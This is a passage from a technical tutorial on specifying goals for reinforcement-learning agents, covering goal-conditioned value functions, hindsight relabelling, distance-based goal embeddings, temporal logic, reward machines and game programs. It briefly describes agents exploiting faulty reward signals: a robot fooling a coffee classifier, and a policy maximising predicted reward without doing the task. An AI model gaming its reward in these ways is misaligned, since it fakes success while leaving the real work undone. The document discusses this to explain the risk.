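If an algorithm produces the reward numbers, the designer still has to write the goal down in some other form, such as a description of how the world should end up. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a designer trains a single policy π(a | s, g) that takes a goal g as an input alongside the state s. Usually g is also a state. The user can send the coffee robot to a different square by changing g, without changing the policy. A matching value function V(s, g) estimates how well the agent can do from s when the goal is g.

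The idea is older than deep learning. In *Learning to Achieve Goals*, Kaelbling (1993) presented an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is running, and found that what the agent learned about one goal helped with others. Another of her algorithms, described in *Hierarchical Distance to Goal*, divides the environment into regions, each with a landmark at its centre. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained one function V(s, g) to generalise over both states s and goals g. They factored observed values into one vector for each state and one for each goal, then learned to produce these vectors from s and g. The vector for a goal is called a goal embedding.

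The reward can be very simple. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, give the agent 1 when s equals g and 0 otherwise, and the run ends there. The best achievable value then depends only on how soon the agent can arrive:

$$V^*(s, g) = \gamma^{\,d^*(s, g)}$$

Here d*(s, g) is the temporal distance, which in a building where every move succeeds is the number of steps on the shortest path. With γ at 0.9, a target four steps away is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. (The earlier sums had one factor of 0.9 fewer, because there the robot earned its reward for the move into the office and here it earns it for being there.)

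### Learning from a near miss

An untrained robot almost never reaches its target state, so it almost never receives a reward. Hindsight relabelling addresses this by replacing the target, after the attempt, with a state the robot did reach. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, credit the technique to Andrychowicz and colleagues' *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017).

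Suppose the robot starts on (4, 6) and its goal is to be in the office, (4, 4), with coffee. It steps left and gets the coffee, but then goes down twice and ends on (3, 4), one square from the office.

| Move | From | To | Reward for "(4, 4) with coffee" | Reward for "(3, 4) with coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (4, 6), no coffee | (3, 6), coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Down | (3, 6), coffee | (3, 5), coffee | 0 | 0 |
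| Down | (3, 5), coffee | (3, 4), coffee | 0 | 1 |

Every reward in the run is zero under the original goal. The algorithm replaces that goal with the final state and recomputes the rewards, which it can do because testing for success only means checking whether the state equals the goal. The same three moves now count as a successful delivery to (3, 4), with a value of 0.9³ from the start. The substitution is valid because the goal doesn't affect where a move leads. A robot that went down from (3, 5) would have landed on (3, 4) whatever its goal was.

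Any later state in the run can be a substitute goal, so three moves give six pairs of a starting point and a goal reached from it. One pair teaches the robot to step left from (4, 6) when its goal is coffee, which is also the right first move for the original errand. A relabelled run shows only one route to its new goal, perhaps a roundabout one, so the learner still has to compare it with others. In one of the algorithms that Sakib and colleagues use, 20% of the value function's training goals are the current state, 50% are later states from the same run, and 30% are random states from the data.

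### The plants again

If the state is a pair (square, coffee flag), the coffee goal is g = (office, 1). Two eight-step routes to the office, one of which runs over a plant, end in the same state at the same time and so earn the same return. Changing g doesn't help, because g can only specify the end state. The earlier routes, four steps over the plant and eight around it, have values of 0.66 and 0.43, so a robot that pursues this goal perfectly will crush the plant.

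The crushed-plant flag works here too. The target becomes (office, coffee, plants intact), which the robot can no longer reach once it has crushed a plant. A photograph of the desired scene would also work as the target, since crushed plants are visible. But breaking a rule such as "don't go through the meeting room" leaves no visible trace, so that rule needs its own flag. If every route that spares the plants is blocked, all policies are worth zero, and the robot has no reason to prefer crushing one plant to crushing five.

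A complete target state also leaves no details open. Colas and colleagues treat such a single point as the strictest kind of goal. A looser kind is a region, such as a pair of coordinates with everything else left open. Neither covers "keep the cup upright", at least with Park and colleagues' reward, because the run ends on arrival. (Whether an agent can join learned goals with "and" or "not" is a separate question.)

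### Describing a goal by its distances

Raw goal states can include irrelevant details. A photograph of the office records the evening light along with the coffee, and a policy may come to depend on the light. Park and colleagues therefore require a goal embedding to be sufficient, meaning that an optimal policy can use it in place of the goal itself, and noise-invariant, meaning that two observations of the same underlying situation get the same embedding.

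Their solution is to describe a goal by its temporal distance from every state. They call this the dual goal representation:

$$\varphi^{\vee}(g) = \big(s \mapsto d^*(s, g)\big)$$

In a corridor of five squares, the fourth square is represented by its distances from the five squares in order, (3, 2, 1, 0, 1), and the second by (1, 0, 1, 2, 3).

To prove sufficiency, let the policy choose, in each state, the action with the highest expected value of γ raised to the listed distance of the next state. This is the expected value of V*, so the choice is optimal. On the third square with the list (3, 2, 1, 0, 1), the robot compares 2 on its left with 0 on its right and goes right. The proof assumes that the policy has a correct model of where each action leads. It shows that the embedding contains enough information, but a network still has to learn to use it.

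Noise invariance assumes that each observation belongs to exactly one underlying state and that success depends only on that state. The morning and evening photographs of the office are then the same distance from any given state, so they have the same list of distances. The result follows almost immediately from this definition of success, and the hard part is learning the distances from photographs.

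Park and colleagues use a fixed set of recorded runs to estimate a transformed distance as the inner product of a state vector and a goal vector, ψ(s)·φ(g). They then give φ(g), usually 256 numbers, to a separate learning algorithm as its description of the goal.

They first tried exact distances on Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button toggles it and its neighbours. Representing both the current board and the goal by their distances from 64 random boards made learning much faster and more successful than using the raw boards.

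They tested the learned dual embedding on OGBench, a benchmark for goal-reaching from recorded data. Over 13 tasks with state observations, its average success rates under three learning algorithms were 41%, 39% and 23%, compared with 34%, 33% and 20% for raw goals. Under the first algorithm, success at rearranging two cubes rose from 35% to 60%, but success at dribbling a football with a four-legged robot fell from 47% to 31%. The dual embedding was also more robust than raw goals when noise was added to the test goals in three environments.

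The dual embedding was best or tied for best in five of seven image-based tasks, but scored 0% on two visual puzzles where raw goals scored 22% and 65%. This is likely because the embedding requires the network to process the goal image separately, whereas with raw goals the network can stack the current and goal images and process them together. When Park and colleagues made the raw-goal network process the two images separately, it also scored 0%.

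### Equally far to the left and to the right

Suppose the robot stands at a junction with the coffee room three squares to the left and the post room three squares to the right. Both are worth 0.9³, about 0.73. If the goal code contains only the distance, it is "3" for either room. The robot can predict the value exactly from this code but can't use it to decide which way to turn. After one step the code changes to 2 or 4, which again fits a goal on either side. A robot with memory could compare the two distances to tell whether it had moved closer, but a policy that sees only the present state and code can only guess.

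Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, use essentially this example, set on the integer line. They are concerned with hierarchical agents, in which a planner picks a nearby subgoal and passes a code for it to a controller, which picks the actions. Designers often train that code to predict value. Hyeon and colleagues write S for the state, G for the goal, V for the best value, A for the best action and Z for the code, and define two gaps:

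$$\Delta_V = I(V; G \mid S, Z) \qquad\qquad \Delta_A = I(A; G \mid S, Z)$$

The value gap and the action gap are both conditional mutual informations. They measure how much someone who already has the state and the code would still learn from the full goal about the value and the best action, respectively. A code is value-sufficient if its value gap is zero and action-sufficient if its action gap is zero. At the junction, with both rooms equally likely, the distance code has a value gap of zero and an action gap of one bit.

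They prove that for any value-sufficient code

$$\Delta_A = I(A; G \mid S, V) - I(A; Z \mid S, V)$$

The first term is the information the goal gives about the action beyond what the value gives, and the second is how much of that information the code retains. For the two rooms, the first term is one bit. A distance code retains none of it, while a signed displacement (−3 or +3) retains all of it.

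This is consistent with Park and colleagues' theorem because the two results concern different kinds of code. The "3" at the junction depends on where the robot is standing. A dual representation depends only on the goal and lists the distance to that goal from every state, so the two rooms have different lists. Hyeon and colleagues prove that a goal-only code that gives exact values from every state must represent every goal differently. If two goals shared a code, a robot standing at the first would get the same value for the second, which would mean that it had arrived there too. They see this as a drawback, because such a code must keep every irrelevant detail of the goal. Park and colleagues avoid that in theory by counting all photographs of one situation as the same goal.

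To test the definitions exactly, Hyeon and colleagues built a 4 × 4 grid world with two cubes, small enough to compute every best action. They tested four hand-made codes and 2,000 random ones. For each code, the agent averaged the best actions of all the goals that the code represented the same way. No learning was involved, so any failure had to come from the code. One code kept only the direction of each displacement, such as "left and up". It lost a lot of information about value, but its action gap was only about 0.0003 and the agent performed well with it. Another code consisted of the exact value. It had no value gap, but its action gap was about 0.23 and the agent had trouble choosing between goals of equal value. Across all the codes, the action gap predicted success much better than the value gap did.

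The proposed fix is to train the code together with the controller, so that the code captures whatever helps predict good actions. If the controller's prediction loss is within ε of the best possible, the action gap is at most ε. On OGBench, this raised a hierarchical agent's success rate from 16% to 41% with three cubes and from 1% to 28% with four. On a cube task with images, the success rate rose from 5% to 53%.

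With three cubes, giving the controller raw subgoals produced 23%. Raw subgoals lose no information, so the action gap can't explain the difference between 23% and 41%. Hyeon and colleagues' explanation is that irrelevant detail makes the subgoal harder for the planner to predict. A code trained to predict the value of each action, rather than of the state alone, reached 32%, so their training method isn't the only one that helps. On one of the two-cube datasets, however, an algorithm with no hierarchy scored 69%, compared with 42% for their agent.

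### Perfect codes and random ones

Researchers usually compare embeddings by changing the training method and the resulting code together, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. To separate them, Sakib and colleagues asked how much better an agent would do with a perfect goal code. They used mazes where every move succeeds, so shortest paths give the exact temporal distances. For each cell, they computed the distances from 256 landmarks (64 in the simplest mazes) and used these in place of Park and colleagues' learned embedding, leaving the rest of the learner unchanged.

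They tried two learners. GCIVL estimates values and then imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to higher value. CRL (contrastive reinforcement learning) learns to tell apart goals that a run later reached and goals taken from elsewhere. The learners controlled a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over two to eight training runs.

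| Maze | Learner | Learned code | Exact code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | GCIVL | 70.9 | 62.7 | −8.2 (−15.6 to −0.7) |
| Point, large | GCIVL | 46.4 | 46.3 | −0.1 (−10.7 to 10.5) |
| Ant, medium | GCIVL | 76.5 | 68.4 | −8.0 (−17.2 to 1.1) |
| Ant, large | GCIVL | 32.2 | 30.0 | −2.2 (−11.3 to 6.9) |
| Humanoid, medium | GCIVL | 27.8 | 34.2 | 6.4 (1.5 to 11.4) |
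| Point, medium | CRL | 37.8 | 57.4 | 19.5 (5.4 to 33.7) |
| Point, large | CRL | 35.4 | 43.0 | 7.6 (−18.8 to 34.1) |
| Ant, medium | CRL | 94.6 | 92.5 | −2.1 (−13.8 to 9.7) |
| Ant, large | CRL | 82.2 | 80.8 | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.2) |

Six of the nine intervals include zero, and the other three are not all on the same side of it. Some are wide enough that a real effect could have been missed. But perfect distances clearly brought no general improvement.

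Perhaps the learned code was already good enough. To check, Sakib and colleagues damaged the exact code by degrees. They measured its quality by reconstructing distances from it, taking the shortest route through any landmark aᵢ:

$$\hat{d}(s, g) = \min_i \big[\, d(a_i, s) + \varphi_i(g) \,\big]$$

They then compared the order of the reconstructed distances with the true order. A trained probe would not have been a useful measure, because a goal's position in a maze determines all its distances, and a probe scored above 0.99 even on raw coordinates. One kind of damage added noise to all the distances, and another only to the furthest quarter. At its worst, the second kind left nearby goals in almost perfect order but ranked distant ones partly in reverse, with a correlation of −0.41. Success in the large ant maze fell by 6.4 points for GCIVL and 5.1 for CRL. In all sixteen settings tested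 there, success stayed within 7.6 points of its level with the undamaged code, and no difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The large point maze under CRL may be an exception. Success was 43.0% with the exact code and between 14.7% and 31.5% with damaged codes. Sakib and colleagues draw no conclusion from this, because they ran each damaged setting only twice and results varied more in this maze than anywhere else.

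Finally, they gave each goal cell a list of random numbers with no distance information. GCIVL reached 31.9% in the large ant maze, about the same as with the exact code (30.0%) or the learned one (32.2%).

Sakib and colleagues also attached the same kind of random code to the agent's current cell instead of the goal's. Success rose to about 71%, compared with 64.7% for exact distances, so the agent didn't need correct distances there either. Only two of the 29 numbers in the ant's observation give its position, and the extra code seems to make positions easier for the network to tell apart. A practical version, which needs no map, adds 256 sines and cosines of the agent's coordinates to the observation. With the learned goal code, it raised GCIVL's success from 32.2% to 83.9%. A wider network had no effect, and rescaling the coordinates reduced success to 7.1%. They leave open exactly why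 the extra numbers help.

### Telling goals apart

These results don't contradict Park and colleagues' sufficiency theorem, because it concerns what information the code contains. They do weaken the natural explanation of the benchmark gains, that accurate distances improve control. In the large ant maze, GCIVL scored 15.7% with raw goals, and the random code improved on that score by as much as the learned dual code did. However, someone with a map had to assign the random codes, whereas the dual code was learned from recorded data. The Lights Out result is also less clear than it looked, because the distance code described the current board as well as the goal, and the improvement could have come from either.

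Sakib and colleagues call goal representations "saturated", which is too strong given some of their own results. In all the comparisons in the table, the network receives the state and the goal code joined into one long input. They also tried cross-attention, in which the network uses the current state to select parts of the goal code. With cross-attention in both the policy and the value function, performance with the exact code rose from 30.0% to 63.2%, but with the learned code it rose only from 32.2% to 36.1%. If cross-attention helped only by encoding the state better, the two codes should have gained about equally. So the quality of a goal code can matter a lot once the network has a way to use it. The learned dual code also performed 12.9 points better than raw goals when the sines and cosines were in place.

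These results fit Hyeon and colleagues' account, which predicts that scrambling the distances should do little harm as long as goals stay distinct. The damaged and random codes still gave each goal cell its own list of numbers, barring coincidences, and so kept the action gap small. A robot at the junction can learn to turn left for one arbitrary label and right for another. The failure that Hyeon and colleagues describe occurs when two goals that require different turns share the same label.

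Arbitrary labels, however, don't help with new goals. A robot can't use a random code to locate a room that never came up in training, whereas a distance code places the room near its neighbours. Schaul and colleagues represented goals as vectors in order to generalise to new ones. The maze data come from agents travelling between random places in the same maze, so the test goals probably lie in cells that the learner has already seen and don't test whether the random code generalises.

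Sakib and colleagues also ran the exact-code comparison only in mazes, so it is still unknown whether accurate distances help a robot arm. Some of Park and colleagues' largest gains were in moving cubes and rearranging objects, and Hyeon and colleagues' results come from the same kind of task. In these tasks, no single pair of coordinates locates the agent. Cross-attention also made GCIVL slightly worse at moving a single cube.

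## The view that a goal is a formula, an automaton or a program

In a formal language, the designer writes the goal as a condition, and the agent succeeds if the condition is met, whatever else is true. Unlike a target state, which must specify every detail of the final scene and can't specify the route, a condition can leave details open and include requirements on the route.

### Conditions on the final state

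Goals already work this way in classical planning, a branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading from one situation to another. A classical planner describes a state as a list of facts, such as "robot on (4, 6)" and "cup full". Each action has preconditions, which must be on the list before the robot can act, and effects, which add facts or delete them. A goal is a logical condition on the list at the end:

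$$\text{coffee in office} \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{plant crushed}$$

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The condition doesn't include the evening light or where the robot ends up, so the planner can ignore both. The designer can use ∨ ("or") to ask for coffee or tea, which no single target state can express. If somebody moves the coffee machine, one fact changes and the planner searches again with the same goal.

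Since 1998, planning researchers have had a common notation for such problems, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Besides goals, PDDL can express preferences, which Davidson and colleagues describe as other costs for the planner to optimise. But like a target state, a condition on the last state can't rule out a walk through the meeting room unless the state includes an extra flag.

### Adding time

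Linear temporal logic applies conditions to a whole run and not just to its end. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a way to reason about computer programs. A run is a sequence of states, one per step, and a formula is true or false at each step. Four operators do most of the work:

| Operator | Symbol | True at step i if |
|---|---|---|
| Next | X φ | φ is true at step i + 1 |
| Eventually | F φ | φ is true at step i or at some later step |
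| Always | G φ | φ is true at step i and at every later step |
| Until | φ U ψ | ψ is true at some step j, either i or later, and φ is true at every step from i to j − 1 |

"Eventually φ" is shorthand for "true until φ", and "always φ" for "not eventually not φ", so "next" and "until" are enough to define the other two.

For the coffee errand, let c stand for "the robot is at the coffee machine", o for "the robot is in the office" and p for "the robot is on a plant". Assume that the robot picks up coffee whenever it reaches the machine. The goal is then

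$$F(c \wedge F\,o) \;\wedge\; G\,\neg p$$

or, in words, "at some point be at the machine and, from there, eventually reach the office; and never be on a plant". The nesting matters. The simpler formula F c ∧ F o asks for a visit to each place in either order, so a robot could meet it by calling at the office first and then going for coffee.

Each additional rule takes one more clause. "Don't go through the meeting room" is G ¬m, where m means being in that room. "Keep the cup upright until you get there" is (upright) U o. "After knocking, wait a step before entering" is G(k → X ¬e), where k is knocking, e is entering and the arrow means "if … then". Deadlines can be written too, but they are clumsy because the formula grows with the deadline. "Reach the office within three steps" is o ∨ X(o ∨ X(o ∨ X o)), and "be back before noon" would be very long if each step lasted a second.

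A formula is either true or false of a run. If the goal is to deliver a cup to the office without crushing a plant, the formula is false both for a robot that crushes a plant on the office doorstep and for one that never sets out. A formula also can't express the goal of delivering as many cups as possible.

### The errand as a reward machine

A reward machine turns such a condition into something a learning agent can use. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) defines it by six components: a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a set of terminal states, a list of true-or-false propositions, a rule for changing state and a rule for giving rewards. After each step the agent takes, the machine's current state and the propositions that are now true determine its next state and the reward.

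The errand needs four internal states: u₀ (no coffee yet), u₁ (has coffee), and two terminal ones, "delivered" and "crushed".

| Internal state | Condition | Next internal state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | p | crushed | 0 |
| u₀ | c | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | p | crushed | 0 |
| u₁ | o | delivered | 1 |
| u₁ | neither | u₁ | 0 |

A plant is on (3, 5), directly below the coffee machine, and two robots start on (4, 6). One goes back the way it came, and the other takes a shortcut.

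| Move | Successful run | Machine | Reward | Failed run | Machine | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left to (3, 6), c true | u₀ → u₁ | 0 | left to (3, 6), c true | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | right to (4, 6) | stays in u₁ | 0 | down to (3, 5), p true | u₁ → crushed | 0 |
| 3 | down to (4, 5) | stays in u₁ | 0 | run over | | |
| 4 | down to (4, 4), o true | u₁ → delivered | 1 | | | |

A robot that goes straight to the office without coffee earns nothing either, because o has no effect in u₀. But its run continues, and it can still fetch the coffee.

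The reward also becomes Markov again when the state is the pair (square, internal state). Moving down into the office earns a reward of 1 from ((4, 5), u₁) and 0 from ((4, 5), u₀). Because the reward is Markov, value iteration and every other standard method apply. The policy has the form π(a | s, u), where u summarises everything about the past that matters to the goal.

In this errand, u is the same as the coffee flag, but the designer doesn't have to think of it, because an algorithm can build the machine from the goal. Li and colleagues note that reward machines can express any goal that can be written in temporal logic over finite runs or as a regular expression. The machine also lets the robot learn more from each step. If the robot steps from (4, 5) into the office without coffee, it can work out from the table that the same step with coffee would have earned 1, much as hindsight relabelling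 let it learn about goals it wasn't pursuing.

Rewards also let a machine express more than true or false. If each delivery takes the machine from u₁ back to u₀ and gives a reward of 1, the robot should deliver as many cups as it can. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a robot standing in lava receives a reward of −1 for every step until it gets out.

The machine may be much larger than the formula. If a robot has to visit six objects in any order, the formula is six short clauses joined by "and", but the machine needs 64 internal states, one for each set of objects the robot might have visited so far. Reward machines also have finite memory, so none can check that the robot has delivered exactly as many cups as people ordered if the number of orders has no upper limit.

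### Who decides that the robot has coffee?

Neither the formula nor the machine specifies how to tell whether a proposition such as c is true. That requires what Li and colleagues call a labelling function, which maps each state to the set of propositions that hold there. On a grid, one line of code can check whether the robot is on (3, 6). But a robot with a camera has to recognise a full cup, and nobody knows how to write that rule by hand. According to Li and colleagues, nearly all deep reinforcement learning with formal languages has avoided this problem by having programmers write the labelling function with access to the simulator's internal data.

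The machine's memory makes grounding errors worse. Suppose a classifier wrongly reports coffee on 1% of the steps when there is none. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in 100 such steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. One false report moves the machine to u₁, where it stays, and the robot then earns its reward for bringing an empty cup. The errors are also unlikely to stay independent, because an agent that learns from these rewards has a reason to find whatever angle of the cup fools the classifier and return to it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Propositions can still be ambiguous or wrong even when a formal language specifies exactly how they combine.

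### Learning the symbols from recordings

They propose learning the labelling function from recorded behaviour in which each step is labelled with the propositions that are true. An agent trains a classifier on these recordings. When it later receives a reward machine that uses the same propositions, it runs the machine on the classifier's output, computes its own rewards and learns by trial and error. Nobody has to program a reward for the new task, and the recordings need not contain an example of it.

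Rewards that come only at the end are hard to find by chance, so the agent also learns from the recordings how close each situation is to making each proposition true or false. It combines these estimates into a potential for shaping, though how far such combinations can be trusted is a question about composition. Li and colleagues left the discount out of the shaping formula because this worked much better in practice, but the usual guarantee then no longer holds. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that raises its potential by 1 and then lowers it again gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 per round trip, whereas it would gain nothing under Ng and colleagues' formula.

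They tested the method in two simulated environments. GeoGrid is an 8 × 8 grid with six coloured triangles and circles. They recorded 5,000 runs of an agent moving through it at random. In DrawerWorld, a robot arm can open two drawers and lift three boxes. They steered the arm by hand and recorded 350 runs, each involving at most one box. Eleven propositions state which drawers are open, which boxes the arm has lifted and which box is in which drawer.

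For comparison, they trained three systems on the same recordings to learn whole tasks without breaking the tasks into propositions. The first was given a temporal-logic description of each run and imitated the recorded actions. The second imitated the runs that succeeded at the test tasks, and the third predicted the rewards for those tasks directly. The table gives average returns over five training runs, scored with the true labels.

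| Task | Best recorded run | Ground-Compose-Reinforce | Without shaping | Best of the three comparison systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0.04 |
| Visit all six objects, in order of colour | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Visit three colours in order, never a triangle | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
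| Lift the red box and hold it up | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the green box, in a drawer if need be, and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

In another task, the arm had to pick up the red, blue and green boxes in turn. No recording showed anything like this, but Li and colleagues report that their agent learned the task, while the comparison systems scored zero.

The two imitators are weak baselines, since on the grid they copied an agent that moved at random. The reward predictor is a better comparison because it had the same labels and advance knowledge of the tasks, but it still failed. On the grid, it predicted almost no reward for anything in three of the four tasks, probably because successful recordings were so rare. With the robot arm, the policy it trained earned high predicted rewards but almost none under the true labels. This is the empty-cup problem on the scale of a whole task.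 Grounding one proposition at a time seems to need far fewer examples, because any recording in which the arm lifts a box helps to teach "lifted", whichever task the box is later used in.

The experiment doesn't test the hardest part of grounding, however. Li and colleagues labelled the recordings with a function they had written by hand. They point out that human annotators could supply the labels instead, but they didn't try it. The agent's inputs were also easy to interpret. The grid "images" already mark each square's colour and shape, and the robot arm received a list of 78 numbers, mainly the positions of objects and of its own gripper, instead of camera pictures. It is much easier to tell from a box's height that it is in the air than to tell from a photograph that a cup is full.

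### Games written as programs

The tasks in the table are the sort that researchers invent. For *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson and colleagues instead put volunteers in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, and asked each to make up a single-player game with a score. Volunteers described the game in their own words, and could then play it and revise it. After removing duplicates, unclear descriptions and games that broke the instructions, the researchers had 98 games and 382 recordings of people moving around the room.

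They then translated every game by hand into a formal language based on PDDL, departing from PDDL where it had no clear way to express something in the games. A program in this language must have a preferences section, which describes what the player should do, and a scoring section, which turns the preferences that a player meets into points. It can also have a setup section ("put the bin on the bed"), a section for the ending condition, or both.

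The following program describes a throwing game. Its throwing rule comes from one participant. The names, variable letters and one-line scoring section are illustrative, and the scoring is about as simple as the language allows.

```
(define (game rug-throw)
  (:domain bedroom)
  (:constraints
    (preference ballInBin
      (exists (?k - ball ?n - hexagonal_bin)
        (then
          (once (and (agent_holds ?k) (on rug agent)))
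          (hold (and (in_motion ?k) (not (agent_holds ?k))))
          (once (and (in ?n ?k) (not (in_motion ?k))))))))
  (:scoring (count ballInBin)))
```

The line with "exists" means that the rule applies to any ball ?k and any hexagonal bin ?n. "Then" introduces a sequence of conditions on consecutive states. "Once" requires a condition in a single state, and "hold" requires one in every state until the next condition takes over. So the player must be on the rug with a ball in hand, the ball must then move without the player touching it, and it must come to rest in the bin. In temporal logic, with r for being on the rug, h for holding the ball, m for the ball being in motion and b for the ball being in the bin, this is

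$$r \wedge h \wedge X\big[(m \wedge \neg h)\; U\; (b \wedge \neg m)\big]$$

The program specifies details that the English description leaves vague. A player can take a run-up from the door, because only the last state before the throw has to be on the rug, and can step off the rug while the ball is in the air. If the ball bounces out of the bin and stops on the floor, the throw doesn't count. Other participants' games have more requirements. In one, the player must throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The language handles conditions like these with "hold-while", which requires other events to happen, in order, while the main condition lasts. An "at-end" operator covers goals about the final state, such as having an object in the top drawer with the drawer shut.

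Goals with the same preferences can have different scoring rules. Suppose a player gets a red ball into the bin twice and a golf ball once. "Count" gives 3 points, "count-once" gives 1, and "count-once-per-objects" gives 2, because two different balls went in. A player could keep scoring with the same ball under "count", but would need a different ball each time under "count-once-per-objects". Scoring expressions can also add, multiply and compare values, and can use the time or the score so far.

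To score a recording, an interpreter turns the program into a state machine modelled on reward machines and steps through the recording with it. A reward-producing program is therefore close to a compact way of writing a large reward machine. It is compact because its variables let one rule cover every ball and bin, whereas a machine with plain propositions would need a separate proposition for each ball and each bin. As in most work on reward machines, code grounds each predicate, such as "in motion", by checking it against the simulator's data.

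### What people's games have in common

Writing the games as programs makes it possible to count their parts. Davidson and colleagues counted each temporal operator together with the condition inside it, ignoring which object was involved, so "holds a ball" and "holds a block" were the same structure. They found 126 different structures, 63 of which appeared only once. The most common, an object moving while nobody holds it, occurred 62 times. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, and three of those are enough to build a simple game of throwing a ball into a bin.

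This is good evidence that people reuse parts. The long tail is harder to interpret. Davidson and colleagues see it as creativity, but a structure can also be unique because a translator wrote down an ordinary idea in an unusual way. This doubt applies less to the choice of objects. People threw balls and stacked blocks. A few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls, although the language would have allowed it. Someone who used a beach ball specified that it should land on the bin, since it was too big to go in.

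### A generator of goals

If people build goals from common parts, a program might be able to do the same. Davidson and colleagues' generator scores how human-like games are and searches for ones that score well.

The scoring function computes 89 features of a game g, φ(g), each between 0 and 1, and takes their weighted sum, f(g) = θ · φ(g). Some features measure the size of the program, and some flag nonsense such as an unused variable or a condition that is always true. Others measure how closely short stretches of the program resemble those in human games. Two features use the recordings to check whether anybody ever did what the game requires.

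The researchers learned the weights θ by contrast. They took each human game, deleted a random part and let the grammar grow a random replacement, which usually gives a program that is grammatical but odd. Doing this 1,024 times for each of the 98 games gave 100,352 bad examples. For a real game g⁺ and its bad examples g₁⁻, g₂⁻ and so on, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{f(g^+)}}{e^{f(g^+)} + \sum_k e^{f(g_k^-)}}$$

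The loss is small when the real game scores far above the bad examples. If all 1,024 bad examples score 5 points lower, the loss is about 2.07, and if they score 10 points lower, it is about 0.05. Widening the gap further barely lowers the loss, so training concentrates on the bad examples that still score high.

Maximising this score alone would produce variations on one good game. The search therefore uses a quality-diversity algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best game it has found in each of many niches. Nine typical preferences, taken mostly from the human games, define the niches, along with the number of preferences in a game and whether it has a setup. There are 2,000 niches, and the human games occupy 47 of them. The search starts from random programs and repeatedly picks a game and alters it, for instance by swapping in part of another game. It keeps the altered game if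 its niche is empty or if it scores higher than the game already there. After about six million attempts, every niche had a game, and half of the 2,000 games scored higher than the median human game. Drawing the same number of programs at random from the grammar filled 251 niches, and 11 of those six million programs passed a basic check for coherence.

A high score shows only that the search worked, so Davidson and colleagues asked 100 people to rate games without knowing where the games came from. There were 30 human games, 30 generated games from the same niches ("matched") and 30 generated games from niches that no human game occupied ("unmatched"). The raters gave 892 evaluations on seven five-point scales. The table shows the average ratings.

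| Scale | Human | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Fun to watch | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.02 |
| Helpful for learning to use the room | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.84 |
| Difficult (3 = about right) | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

In the main statistical analysis, matched games didn't differ significantly from human ones on any scale. Unmatched games were significantly less understandable, less fun to play, less fun to watch and less human-like than both, even after the researchers dropped the ten with the lowest scores. Unmatched games often combine sensible parts that don't belong together, such as throwing golf balls and arranging blocks.

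The matched games aren't simply copies of the human games. When Davidson and colleagues checked which recorded actions would count towards each game, only 7 of the 30 pairs shared more than half of them. The paper's claim that the two groups are "indistinguishable" in human-likeness is too strong, because raters agreed poorly with each other, and noisy ratings can hide a real difference. On the scale of the statistical model, the gap in human-likeness between human and matched games was 0.20 with a standard error of 0.27, so the data are compatible with a gap of up to about 0.7. The gap between human and unmatched games was 1.40. Raters also never saw the participants' own words, because GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote the descriptions of all the games from their programs. This may be why even the human games scored below "moderately human-like".

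The scoring function favors typical games. Raters found higher-scoring games clearer and more fun but less creative, and simple throwing games scored highest. The function works best on games similar to those people have already created. The researchers repeated the search with 20 human games held out and got equally good results in those games' niches, but they measured quality with the scoring function, not with human raters.

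### Objections to the programs

The most serious objection is that the translation depended on Davidson and colleagues' judgement. They read each description, decided what the person meant and wrote the program, changing the language as they went. They also left out games that relied too much on personal judgement, and two that were too complex to model. So all 98 games fit the language partly because of how the researchers chose the games and built the language. They acknowledge that the translation may be arbitrary, and check it by testing whether each participant's own play meets the conditions of their program. Of the 98 participants, 86 met at least one part of their program, and 56 met every part. This suggests there are few gross errors, but the check can't detect subtle ones. A player who takes a ball to the rug and throws it into the bin will satisfy the program above whether or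 not they meant standing on the rug to be a rule.

The vocabulary is also fixed. The language has words for balls, bins, "on" and "in motion" because it was written for a bedroom. A kitchen would need a new list of words, and new code to connect those words to the kitchen. Davidson and colleagues accept this, and expect the framework to carry over with a new vocabulary. They are less sure about a goal like "I want to do well in school", which has no obvious program in any vocabulary. They suggest it might correspond to a probability distribution over programs. That could represent a pupil who hasn't decided whether marks or understanding matter more, but somebody would still have to write the candidate programs.

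Finally, Davidson and colleagues did not train an agent to pursue these goals. They argue that richer goals would help artificial agents explore and adapt, but leave testing this to future work. Li and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism because their agents learned from reward machines, though those machines had only a handful of propositions and no variables. A person who reads the throwing program knows at once what to do, whereas an agent that learns from the program's score would first have to get a ball into a bin by accident.

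### Language models as translators

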